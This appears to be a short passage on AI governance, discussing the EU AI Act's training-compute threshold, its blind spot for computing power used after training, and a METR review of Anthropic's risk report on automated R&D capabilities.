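Governments would need a measurable criterion to base an agreement on. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold resembles the rule requiring observers on tuna vessels above a certain size, and it is fairly easy to apply. But Osogami points out that much of an agent's reasoning ability can now come from computing power used after training, which the threshold doesn't count.

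Testing abilities directly is harder, even with good access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. It also says those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
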